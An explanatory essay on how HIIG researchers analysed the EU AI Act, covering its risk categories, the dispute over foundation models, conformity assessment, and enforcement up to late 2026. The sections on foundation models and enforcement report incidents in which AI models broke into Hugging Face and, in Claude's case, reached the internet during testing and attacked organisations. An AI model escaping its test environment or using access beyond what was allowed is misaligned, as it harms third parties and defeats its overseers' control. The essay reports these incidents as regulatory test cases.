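# HIIG researchers on the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2024

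## The institute, the law and the texts

The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) is a research institute in Berlin that studies how digital technology and society shape each other. Several of its researchers wrote about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), during the last months of the negotiations and after the EU adopted it in May 2024. They wrote as individuals. HIIG notes under its blog posts that they do not necessarily represent the institute's view, and some co-authors worked elsewhere.

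### HIIG and its funding

Humboldt University, the University of the Arts and the WZB Social Science Center, all in Berlin, founded HIIG with the Hans Bredow Institute, a media research institute in Hamburg, as a partner. Google funded it. Eric Schmidt, then head of the company, announced in February 2011 that Google would support such an institute (Google, 2011), and HIIG describes the money as an unrestricted gift. The partners held an opening symposium in October 2011, but the institute did not enter the commercial register until 28 March 2012, so sources differ on which year it was founded.

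HIIG is legally a gGmbH, a limited company with non-profit status. Its only shareholder is a foundation, the Stiftung Internet und Gesellschaft, according to HIIG's transparency declaration, *Selbstverpflichtung Initiative Transparente Zivilgesellschaft (ITZ)* (2026). At the end of 2025, the institute had 11 full-time and 20 part-time employees, including student assistants.

Google's role matters here because the company builds AI systems and models that the AI Act regulates. In 2023, when negotiations over the Act were at their most intense, Google was still financing the institute through GFI, a non-profit funding company. The supervisory board of the parent foundation then included Eveline Metzen, who directed Google's government affairs and public policy in the German-speaking countries. HIIG reports both facts in its *Transparenzbericht für das Geschäftsjahr vom 01. Januar bis 31. Dezember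 2023* (2025) and adds that board members take no instructions. As further safeguards, research directors with posts at academic institutions set the agenda and an international advisory board reviews it, according to HIIG's *Financing*. Google's institutional funding ended after eleven years, and three foundations (Joachim Herz, Mercator, and Science and Democracy) have provided it since 2025. GFI keeps its seat on the foundation's board, according to HIIG's *Structure and organisation of the institute*.

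### How the institute came to the subject

HIIG's interest in AI rules predates the Act. In January 2020 the institute founded the AI & Society Lab to connect researchers with business, politics and civil society. In HIIG's *5 Questions for the AI & Society Lab* (2020), the research director Wolfgang Schulz complained that people talked a great deal about high-level ethical principles but had few ways to put them into practice. As an example, Schulz said that explaining an AI decision by identifying which artificial neuron "flipped" rarely helps the person affected. Theresa Züger, who leads the Lab, wanted it to develop the idea of public interest AI, or AI that serves society as a whole.

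A month after the Lab's founding, the European Commission published a White Paper on AI and invited comments. The Lab and the Commission's Representation in Germany responded with four roundtables, on decentralised data, inclusion, sustainability and women in technology. At the roundtable on inclusion, participants discussed the White Paper's central suggestion that rules should grow stricter with the risk of a use, and its choice of human resources as a high-risk field. Several wanted a strong right to information for workers and citizens. Carla Hustedt of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, doubted that risk should be judged by sector and proposed criteria for finding the most problematic cases within each one. HIIG's account of the meetings, *Roundtable dialogues for the future of AI in Europe*, was first published on a Commission website on 26 February 2021, two months before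 the draft law. The Lab therefore already had a working contact with the Commission and a programme of turning principles into practice when the proposal arrived. This partly explains why its members later wrote more about standards, auditors and human supervisors than about ethics.

### What the Act requires

The AI Act is a product safety law. The Berlin advocacy group AlgorithmWatch explains in *A guide to the AI Act, the EU's new AI rulebook* (2022, updated 2025) that it deals mainly with AI systems and the people who develop them. The law is also risk-based, meaning that its rules depend on how much harm a use of AI could do, so the same technique can be heavily regulated in hiring and not at all in a video game. Oskar Gstrein, a governance scholar at the University of Groningen, describes four risk levels in the Commission's draft (2022, in *European AI Regulation*), and the adopted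 law kept them.

| Level of risk | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | A system that purposely manipulates people to their detriment | Ban |
| High | Software that rates employees | Extensive duties before and after sale |
| Limited | A chatbot | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or none | An email spam filter | No new duties |

Most of the text concerns the high-risk level. A system can fall into this level because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a toy or a lift, or because its use is listed under one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. During the negotiations, the legislators added separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which fit badly into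 a scheme that sorts AI by use because people can adapt them to many tasks.

The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. If a software firm sells a bank a program for rating job applicants, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. But if the bank commissions the program and runs it under its own name, the bank is also a provider. Public authorities can be providers, whether or not they charge for the system.

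Providers of high-risk systems have most of the obligations. They must manage risks throughout the system's life cycle and control the quality of training and test data. They must write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and give deployers the information they need to use the system properly. They must design the system to allow human oversight and make it accurate, robust and secure against attack. Before selling the system, they must show that it meets these requirements in a conformity assessment, which they can often carry out themselves.

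Deployers have fewer duties than providers. They must ensure human oversight, stop using a system that malfunctions or causes harm, and inform the provider and the authorities. In the public sector, they must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. Anyone significantly affected by an AI-based decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role, though AlgorithmWatch questions how meaningful the answers will be.

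The maximum fine for banned practices rose from €30 million or 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover in the Commission's proposal to €35 million or 7 percent in the adopted Act. The maximum fell from €20 million or 4 percent to €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches, and from €10 million or 2 percent to €7.5 million or 1 percent for supplying incorrect information. The Act does not cover military, defence and national security uses, but it does apply to companies outside the EU that sell AI systems there.

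### From proposal to law

For some years the EU relied on voluntary ethics for AI. The Commission published an AI strategy in 2018 and convened an expert group the same year. The group's guidelines for trustworthy AI set out seven requirements, including human oversight, transparency and accountability. On 21 April 2021, the Commission turned to binding law and proposed a regulation with 85 articles and nine annexes.

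The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then agreed on its version of the law on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament voted on its version on 14 June 2023. The Parliament's vote alarmed parts of the industry. Leif-Nissen Lundbæk, who heads the AI company Xayn, wrote that the law was an existential matter for many young technology firms (Lundbæk (2023), in *With the AI Act, implementation must also be considered*).

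Parliament, Council and Commission negotiated the final text in a trilogue, a series of closed meetings, and reached a political deal in December 2023. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for legal scholars, observers feared that the German, French and Italian governments might still block the law, but the member states' permanent representatives approved the compromise text on 2 February 2024. Parliament approved the Act on 13 March, the Council adopted it on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties apply in stages, beginning with the bans in February 2025.

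The writers discuss different versions of the law. Gstrein analysed the Commission's 2021 draft. In a November 2023 post, Vincent Hofmann described a text still under negotiation and cited the draft's article numbers, some of which belong to other provisions in the adopted Act.

### The texts

HIIG's researchers seem to have published little about the Commission's proposal while it was new, and the substantial texts connected with HIIG date from late 2023 and 2024. The publication list on HIIG's *Theresa Züger, Dr*, the profile page of the Lab's head, has no title from 2021 or 2022 that names the Act. Züger and colleagues published a primer in 2022 on how to explain automated decisions, and Hofmann discussed the same problem in *Explaining AI*, but the standard there was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Hannah Ruschemeier, who contributed to the later texts,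 did respond early, but from another institution. A legal scholar then at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies in Bochum, she critically examined the proposal with Ebers, Hoch and colleagues in 2021.

The earliest text is Hofmann's *EU AI Act* (2023), a blog post published on 14 November about who decides whether a high-risk system complies. Hofmann was then a researcher at the AI & Society Lab and has since left.

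*Searching for harmonised rules*, a scholarly chapter on the logic and weaknesses of the final Act, appeared in 2024. Ruschemeier wrote it with Jascha Bareis, an associated researcher at HIIG whose main post was at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis in Karlsruhe.

Also in 2024, Züger published a German-language blog post with Philipp Mahlow and L. Kauter on whether automated processes need "humans in the loop", people who take part to improve or check the decisions.

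In 2025, Züger, Mahlow and two other colleagues from the project Human in the Loop? followed with a report presenting findings on credit lending for the financial sector.

HIIG researchers' work on the AI Act is a small body of writing and does not represent an institutional position. It also does not appear to favour the institute's main donor at the time. Hofmann, for example, warned that private companies that certify AI systems could become economically dependent on the firms they check.

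### Two events and an article on human dignity

On 29 August 2022 HIIG and the University of Groningen's Data Research Centre held a livestreamed two-hour panel discussion in Berlin on the criminal and harmful use of AI. HIIG's *Malicious (ab)use of Artificial Intelligence* set out the premise that AI can increase the scale and reach of attacks, though it does not always make them more sophisticated, and gave AI-based cyberattacks and deepfakes as examples. The organisers asked the speakers which risks were most pressing, whom they targeted and how to reduce them. Gstrein and Andrej Zwitter, both of Groningen, spoke alongside the legal scholar Clara Iglesias Keller and the platform researcher Daria Dergacheva. Taís Blauth, a former HIIG fellow who had written an overview of malicious AI use with Gstrein and Zwitter, moderated the questions.

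The announcement does not mention the AI Act, but Gstrein writes in a footnote that his article on the Act, published later that year, benefited from the discussions around the event. It is unclear how much, since crime is a marginal subject in the article.

Gstrein asks whether the EU put global influence before human dignity when it wrote the Act. He is referring to the "Brussels Effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the EU's power to set rules for the world's markets on its own. Firms that want to sell in Europe must meet European rules, and it is often cheaper for them to make one product to that standard for every market than to make several versions. The effect depends on the EU having a large market, the capacity to regulate, strict standards, consumers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and products that firms cannot cheaply vary by region.

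Gstrein's suspicion starts with the draft's legal basis. After the GDPR, many experts had expected the Commission to propose a law built around human rights. The draft cites the treaty article on personal data, but its main basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which serves to harmonise the single market. Gstrein then examines the bans, where dignity ought to count most, and finds gaps in them. The draft prohibited social scoring by public authorities but allowed credit scoring as a high-risk use, and in his account China's social credit systems grew out of this kind of private scoring. It also prohibited live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child. He argues that police would need the equipment permanently in place at stations, airports and stadiums to use the exceptions, and would be tempted to use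 it for other purposes.

He was also pessimistic about enforcement. The draft added a new layer of national authorities to a system in which 22 of Europe's data protection authorities had already reported that their budgets were too small for their work.

The adopted Act addresses some of these concerns. Its ban on social scoring now covers private actors as well as public authorities, but credit scoring is still permitted as a high-risk use, so part of what Gstrein worried about remains possible. The Act keeps the exceptions for police, with some safeguards for live identification. AlgorithmWatch objects that it sets a very low bar for identifying people from recordings afterwards. Gstrein's argument about permanent equipment is a forecast with no European case to support it, but nothing in the final text removes its premise.

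Gstrein declined to answer his main question with a yes or no. He thought the draft drew on too many traditions at once, from product standards to rights-based bans, and the negotiations were still under way. He expected the law to be flawed and less influential than the GDPR, but still to become a point of reference worldwide because no comparable power was willing to regulate AI so broadly. He also guessed, correctly, that the negotiations might be finished in the second half of 2023.

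The other event was a panel on 29 January 2024, by which time ChatGPT had changed the public debate. HIIG and ZeMKI, the University of Bremen's centre for media and communication research, organised it with AlgorithmWatch and the Museum of Communication in Berlin, which hosted it. It was part of the closing conference of Shaping 21st Century AI, a research project on public debate about AI in Germany, France, Britain and Canada. HIIG's title for the panel, *Not my Existential Risk! The politics of controversy in an age of AI*, shows the organisers' leaning. Technologists and heads of government had begun to warn that AI might wipe out humanity, and the organisers asked whether such warnings deserved priority over discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, which activists, journalists and researchers had already put on the agenda.

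Christian Katzenbach, who works at Bremen and HIIG, was to host, and the sociologist Noortje Marres was to moderate. The announced speakers included Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, Mark Scott of the news outlet Politico, Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the legal scholar Gloria González Fuster. According to ZeMKI's programme, the conference the next day had its own session on regulation. There is no evidence that either event influenced the law. The Berlin panel came four days before the member states' representatives voted on the text, and negotiators had already settled its substance in December.

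## Risk categories and the dispute over foundation models

Hannah Ruschemeier and Jascha Bareis posted *Searching for harmonised rules* as a preprint in June 2024, and it became a book chapter in 2025. They explain the law to readers from other disciplines and ask whether it limits the power of the companies that dominate AI. Bareis had raised the same question in December 2023, when the EU seemed close to exempting foundation models from binding rules. The final Act calls foundation models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, general-purpose AI models.

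### Regulation as a limit on power

Ruschemeier and Bareis start from the premise that regulating AI means regulating power. Law both legitimises and limits power, so they see the Act as a constitutional matter. They locate the power of AI companies in infrastructure, data and knowledge.

A few companies own the clouds, app stores and models that everyone else needs. During the pandemic, for example, governments needed Google's and Apple's app stores to launch contact-tracing apps successfully. These companies also offer free services in return for data about users' behaviour, from which they can predict a person's creditworthiness, health or sexual orientation. The researchers think no private firms have ever had such insight into people's lives. Chatbots produce statistically likely text that can sound authoritative when it is false, and search engines then index it. The researchers expect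 a crisis in which people can no longer recognise reliable information even when they find it, but they have less evidence for this forecast than for the dependence on infrastructure.

They therefore doubt the Act's design. The EU's platform laws, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act, put extra duties on the largest companies, whereas the AI Act mostly sorts systems by context of use, and many of its high-risk contexts are in the public sector. Parliament wanted the high-risk list to include the recommender systems of very large platforms, which choose what people see on social media, but the final text left them out. Ruschemeier and Bareis count this among the Act's main gaps. The DSA partly fills it by requiring those platforms to assess and reduce the risks of these systems. The Commission has also used the DSA against generative AI. In January 2026 it opened an investigation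 into X after manipulated sexual images from the chatbot Grok appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### A product-safety method for fundamental rights

In describing the risk levels, Ruschemeier and Bareis focus on the conditions attached to each. The Act bans eight practices, including untargeted scraping of faces from the internet and emotion recognition at work and in schools. The ban on systems that exploit a person's age, disability or poverty applies only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Ruschemeier and Bareis wonder whether a game that pushes children into overpriced purchases would qualify. The high-risk level matters most in practice, and the Commission expected 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the market to fall into it.

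The HIIG researchers' central criticism is that the Act protects fundamental rights with a method from product safety law. That method suits a product such as a lift, because the manufacturer knows the product, its purpose is fixed, and engineers can measure how often it fails and whom it injures. AI systems, however, keep changing after sale, several companies may have contributed to them, and customers use them in ways the original developer never planned.

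The two fields also understand risk differently. Risk-based regulation, which spread in the English-speaking world in the 1980s and 1990s and then shaped EU rules on chemicals and food, sets a tolerable level of harm. But someone can violate a right without causing measurable damage. An authority that unlawfully collects a person's data has infringed that person's rights even if nothing else happens. Ruschemeier and Bareis therefore object to schemes that score AI systems for fairness or privacy and give them labels like those on washing machines.

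The Act's third aim is to create a competitive common market, so it has to encourage companies to sell AI across Europe while also restraining them. The researchers call this an attempt to square the circle.

Other scholars share part of this diagnosis. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) treats the extension of product law from health and safety to fundamental rights as a major source of uncertainty, and a handbook chapter, *The European Union’s AI Act*, finds good reasons to be sceptical of the law's architecture. But Ruschemeier and Bareis do not describe an alternative in any detail. They want law to act before harm occurs, and product safety law does that better than lawsuits, which usually come afterwards. The Act also leaves the GDPR in force. The criticism is strongest where a company must prove with numbers that its system respects a right.

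The researchers use Australia's "Robodebt" scheme to show that harm depends more on the social setting than on the technique. The scheme, which needed no machine learning, compared welfare payments with averaged annual incomes and wrongly treated recipients as cheats until the government scrapped it in 2020. Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, because Article 3 covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and recital 12 excludes those that merely execute rules written by people. The researchers read the definition of AI as broad enough to include such simple programs, but Robodebt's exclusion would support their complaint that the definition is too technical.

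### Three criticisms against the text

Article 6(3) lets a provider decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the high-risk list. Ruschemeier and Bareis fear that developers will deliberately misclassify their products. Their quotation of the article makes the exemption appear to cover systems that significantly influence a decision. The adopted text in fact exempts a system only if it poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do something limited, such as a narrow procedural task, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid its duties. But the provider makes the first judgement alone, so the fear is reasonable for products that no authority has examined.

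Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for risk assessment in life and health insurance. Ruschemeier and Bareis find it odd to concentrate on public bodies, which are already bound by fundamental rights, and they call the weak assessment one of the Act's most significant failures. The text supports their criticism, since a private company that uses AI to select staff does not have to make the assessment, even though employment is on the high-risk list. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting on a template for the assessment and that the duty applies from 2 December 2027.

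The chapter also faults the Act for having no equivalent to Article 88 of the GDPR, which lets member states make more specific rules for the workplace. This objection seems to come from criticism of the draft, because Article 2(11) of the adopted Act allows member states to keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.

### The deadlock of 10 November 2023

The rules for foundation models came late and nearly failed. In *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, a Verfassungsblog post dated 5 December 2023, Bareis described the dispute on the eve of what was meant to be the last negotiating session. Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council had proposed a tiered approach, with stricter rules for "high-impact" models. Before release, developers would have had to test whether people could get around a model's safeguards (red-teaming). After release, outsiders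 would have audited the model and its data for bias and security problems.

On 10 November the talks stalled because Germany, France and Italy rejected tighter rules for foundation models. The three governments then published a plan for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Bareis considered this a statement of lofty principles that nobody would check or enforce. On 28 November AI experts wrote to the German government that dropping foundation models would be remembered as a historic failure.

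Bareis blamed lobbying and identified three stories that companies told politicians, one of which was that their technology is indispensable. That story narrows the debate to how society should introduce AI and sidelines solutions that don't use it. Bareis called the dependence a myth for now, but expected it to become real if public administrations let technology companies build their central infrastructure.

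Another story was that Europe must keep up with China. Bareis asked why the EU would want to compete with a state that uses AI to monitor its people, and noted that even the United States had just ordered developers to report their safety tests. This reply is less convincing, since a country can compete for customers without copying Chinese surveillance, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

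The third story was that companies can govern themselves responsibly. Bareis saw the many corporate ethics codes as a way to escape regulation, and asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforced it.

The post's lobbying figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate influence. The best-known figure is the over €97 million a year that the digital industry spent on lobbying the EU, more than the pharmaceutical, fossil fuel, finance or chemical industries. It comes from *The Lobby Network*, a 2021 report by the group and the German organisation LobbyControl. Bareis attributes the sum to "BigTech", which is too narrow because it covers 612 companies and associations with an interest in digital policy. Industry lobbyists also had 192 of 271 meetings with the Commission about the two platform laws, and three quarters of Google's and Meta's EU lobbyists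 had previously worked for public bodies.

None of these numbers concerns foundation models. The later chapter reports that industry had 86 percent of the Commission's closed-door meetings on the AI Act itself in 2023, "73 out of 98". But 73 out of 98 is 74 percent, so at least one of the numbers is wrong, though both give industry a large majority. The figures show that companies had money and access, but not that lobbying changed the three governments' minds. Personal ties are better evidence of that. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral, a Paris company that opposed the stricter rules.

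### A hiring tool on a rented model

Bareis's main economic argument was that exempting foundation models would move all compliance and liability costs from the biggest developers to the thousands of small firms and public agencies that build on their work.

Suppose a firm with ten employees sells a program that ranks job applicants, using a language model rented from a large company. The model has learned to rate applicants with career breaks lower, which puts many mothers at a disadvantage. Because employment is a high-risk area, the small firm must manage this risk and show that its program is accurate. It can test the rankings and change its instructions to the model, but it cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. Under the three governments' plan, it would have depended on whatever information the developer disclosed under a code of conduct. A hundred other firms using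 the model might each have to discover the same bias, though the developer could perhaps have corrected it once for all of them.

The example supports Bareis's point about efficiency, but "all" the costs is an exaggeration. The small firm would also have had high-risk duties under the tiered proposal. The Commission's 2021 draft contained no separate duties for models, so the plan would have divided the costs much as that draft did. Some biases also come from the way a firm uses a model, and the model's developer cannot foresee every use.

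### The case for regulating uses

The German, French and Italian governments argued that risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology. The same model can translate a menu or rank job applicants, and only the ranking threatens anyone's rights. A law that regulates the ranking covers this danger whatever technique is used, and leaves harmless uses alone. The original draft of the Act followed the same logic. The governments did want developers to publish model cards, documents that describe what a model can do and where it fails. They also left open later sanctions if developers broke the code. Bareis was right that the plan had no penalties at the start, but did not mention that sanctions could follow.

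They also wanted to protect European developers. Testing and paperwork cost a young company a larger share of its budget than they cost Google, so strict rules could help the most powerful companies. Europe would then depend even more on American models, which Ruschemeier and Bareis themselves warn about.

Bareis largely avoided this difficulty by listing Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha as "BigTech" alongside Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Mistral was then about seven months old. Its interests overlapped with those of the American companies in this dispute, but it was also competing with them for customers. The later chapter corrects this by calling the two European companies start-ups that joined forces with Big Tech. Microsoft's investment in Mistral, announced in February 2024, gave some support to the suspicion of a common interest.

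*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* notes that a law that looks only at uses risked missing general-purpose models. A more direct objection is that rules that apply only to a customer's use of AI would not cover damage done during testing, as happened in 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, recounts that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and that Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

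### The rules that emerged

The December 2023 deal imposed binding duties on foundation models and kept a stricter tier, but it also gave a code of practice a large role.

| | Tiered proposal | German, French and Italian plan | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter tier | "High-impact" models | None | Models with systemic risk |
| Safety testing | Red-teaming before release | Up to the code of conduct | Evaluation, including adversarial testing |
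| Outside check | Audit after release | None at first | The AI Office may evaluate a model |
| Force | Binding | Sanctions possible later | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and inform the firms that build on their models, though many open-source models are exempt from both duties. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, as the Greek copyright organisation OPI explains. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Ruschemeier and Bareis complain that lobbyists turned Parliament's binding rights assessment for general-purpose AI into "mere transparency rules". That description is mostly accurate for ordinary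 models but wrong for those with systemic risk.

In the hiring example, the model's developer now has to tell the small firm what the model can and cannot do. If the firm finds the documentation inadequate, it can complain to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises models. But the firm still bears most of the responsibility, because it keeps its own duties as the provider of a high-risk system. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027.

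A model is presumed to belong to the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The chapter calls these operations "per second", but the threshold counts the total over the whole training. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission's guidelines treat a model that can generate language as general-purpose from 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the upper-tier threshold.

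Ruschemeier and Bareis object that legislators never explained why a model below the computing-power threshold should be less dangerous to society. They have a point, because a small model that screens welfare claims can do more damage to rights than a large one that writes poems. Computing power is still a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model can do. The threshold is also less rigid than the chapter suggests, since a provider can argue that its model does not belong in the tier, and the Commission can add a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users.

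The code of practice followed in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in another way that it meets its legal duties. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed, and Meta refused. Most developers of the most advanced models have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The three governments thus got a code, but it has the legal backing that Bareis had said their plan lacked.

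### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties for model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes, impose fines and take a model off the market. It prefers to begin with technical talks.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, found in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision was very cooperative before August and has been more demanding since.

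It is doubtful that the Office has enough staff. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission presented a new enforcement team of 38 in July. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and others warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Bareis's worry about the missing external check therefore still applies, though less strongly. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

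That break-in and the Claude incidents have become the first big test of the rules. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about them, and it has since asked for more detail on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

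Ruschemeier and Bareis anticipated this difficulty. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so they concluded that training a model falls outside the Act. They were unsure how the exemption for scientific research would apply to large companies' laboratories. Their conclusion about training is too broad, because developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. People familiar with the Commission's thinking say that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

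## Who decides whether a system complies, and what Germany had to settle

The Commission itself supervises the developers of general-purpose models, but many more bodies have a say over high-risk systems. Vincent Hofmann described these bodies in the HIIG post "EU AI Act – Who fills the act with life?". The draft Act did not specify how much risk was acceptable or how good the training data had to be, and Hofmann asked who would decide.

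### Two ways to show compliance

The Act contains two procedures for the conformity assessment of a high-risk system.

Under internal control, the provider assesses its own system, and no outsider has to examine it before it goes on sale. The provider checks that its quality management follows the Act and uses the technical documentation to check whether the system meets each requirement. It also confirms that the way it designed the system and its plans for monitoring it after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

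Under the other procedure, a notified body checks whether the system complies. This is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has approved to do so. Hofmann mentions only that it examines the technical documentation, but it also assesses the provider's quality management, can demand further tests, and carries out audits after issuing a certificate.

The draft provisions that Hofmann cites correspond to the adopted Act as follows.

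| Subject | Draft | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's duty to have the system assessed | Article 19 | Article 16(f) |
| Choice of procedure | Article 43 | Article 43 |
| Independence of the authority that approves notified bodies | Article 30(3) | Article 28(3) |
| Requirements for notified bodies | Article 33 | Article 31 |
| Highest fine | 6 percent of worldwide turnover | 7 percent for banned practices, 3 percent for breaches of high-risk duties (Article 99) |

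The 6 percent in the post was the draft's maximum fine for the most serious breaches. Under the adopted Act, the 3 percent maximum applies to a provider that skips the assessment and to a notified body that fails to meet its own obligations. For smaller firms, the maximum is 3 percent or €15 million, whichever is lower.

### One system, four levels of decision

Hofmann identifies four levels that share the power to decide whether a system complies. Suppose a company sells a program that scores warehouse workers on speed and errors and suggests whom to promote. Hofmann gives software that evaluates employees as an example of a high-risk system.

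The EU's legislators decide which systems are high-risk. The warehouse program is on their list because the employment category covers systems that evaluate workers' performance or influence promotions and dismissals. The company cannot use the exemption in Article 6(3), because scoring a person's performance at work is profiling.

The Commission can then spell out the requirements in implementing acts. Hofmann thought these acts might considerably reduce the leeway of authorities and notified bodies. Under Article 41 of the adopted Act, the Commission may write such "common specifications" only if the standards organisations have, for example, refused its request or missed the deadline, and no suitable standard is expected soon. A specification could prescribe how to test the warehouse scores for bias, and the company would have to follow it or justify an equivalent solution.

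Most of the detail should come from CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of the German standards institute DIN. They set up a joint technical committee on AI in early 2021. A system that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance another way, but Hofmann expected most to use the standards because that is cheaper and legally safer. The Act's practical effect would therefore depend largely on the standards.

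This gives the committee considerable influence over the warehouse workers. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard might have to settle whether a good average is enough or whether the scores must be equally accurate for older workers, a question of fairness that engineering cannot answer. Hofmann notes that ANEC represents users in the process. But ANEC is a consumer organisation, so workers depend on trade unions to represent them. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* also discusses who is represented in standard-setting, along with the standards' complexity, accessibility and timing.

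At Hofmann's last level, a national notifying authority approves the notified bodies, which judge individual systems. The warehouse program never reaches this level because Article 43(2) requires internal control for employment systems.

### Which systems need a notified body

In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) work out in detail which systems must use which procedure, which Hofmann does not explain. They work for the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of testing organisations.

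| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| The seven other listed areas, including employment, education and credit | The provider |
| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, often a notified body |

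For biometric systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the notified body. For cars and aircraft, the EU will write the AI requirements into the laws of those sectors.

Hofmann's fourth level thus covers biometrics and many products, but not most of the uses that made the Act controversial. An employer's scoring program or a bank's credit model, for example, needs no independent examination before sale. The Commission may extend the notified-body procedure to the other listed areas, which could make the fourth level more important.

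The product category also has gaps. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product's own safety law requires an outside assessment, and most of those laws are older than the AI Act. Jacobs and colleagues point out that most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, even when they are dangerous, so the high-risk rules don't cover AI in those devices.

They also found that some product procedures examine the product but not the provider's quality management. A single inspection can miss bias that grows as the system is used. The Commission proposed a correction in 2025, but the researchers warned that it would in some cases let assessors check the quality management without ever testing the system. The adopted amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the assessment of such products to cover both the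 system and the quality management.

### The comparison with Wirecard

Hofmann mainly questions the notified bodies' independence. Like financial auditors, they are private, profit-oriented firms that certify whether a client obeys the law. Hofmann recalls that many people blamed this kind of private supervision for the Wirecard scandal. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after €1.9 billion on its books turned out not to exist. The audit firm EY had approved its accounts for years.

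In the post, Hofmann names two safeguards against auditors' dependence on their clients: separating auditing from consulting, and making companies change their audit firm every ten years. Hofmann finds no such rules in the AI Act and warns that notified bodies could become economically dependent on providers, or at least let money influence their decisions.

As Hofmann acknowledges, the draft required notified bodies to be independent. It did so only in general terms, so the complaint about consulting seems fair to the draft, but it no longer applies to the adopted law. According to the European Commission's *Article 31*, a notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help to design, market or use high-risk AI, and the body may not offer consultancy that could conflict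 with its judgement. EU product law already included this ban, in almost the same wording, in the chapter *Conformity assessment bodies* of a 2016 rail directive.

The Act still has no rotation rule. A certificate lasts at most four years for a listed use and five for a product, but the same body can renew it. Compulsory rotation would probably not help much. EY had audited Wirecard for about ten years, so a ten-year limit would have taken effect only around the time of the collapse. Rotation would also be hard to organise while few bodies have the necessary expertise.

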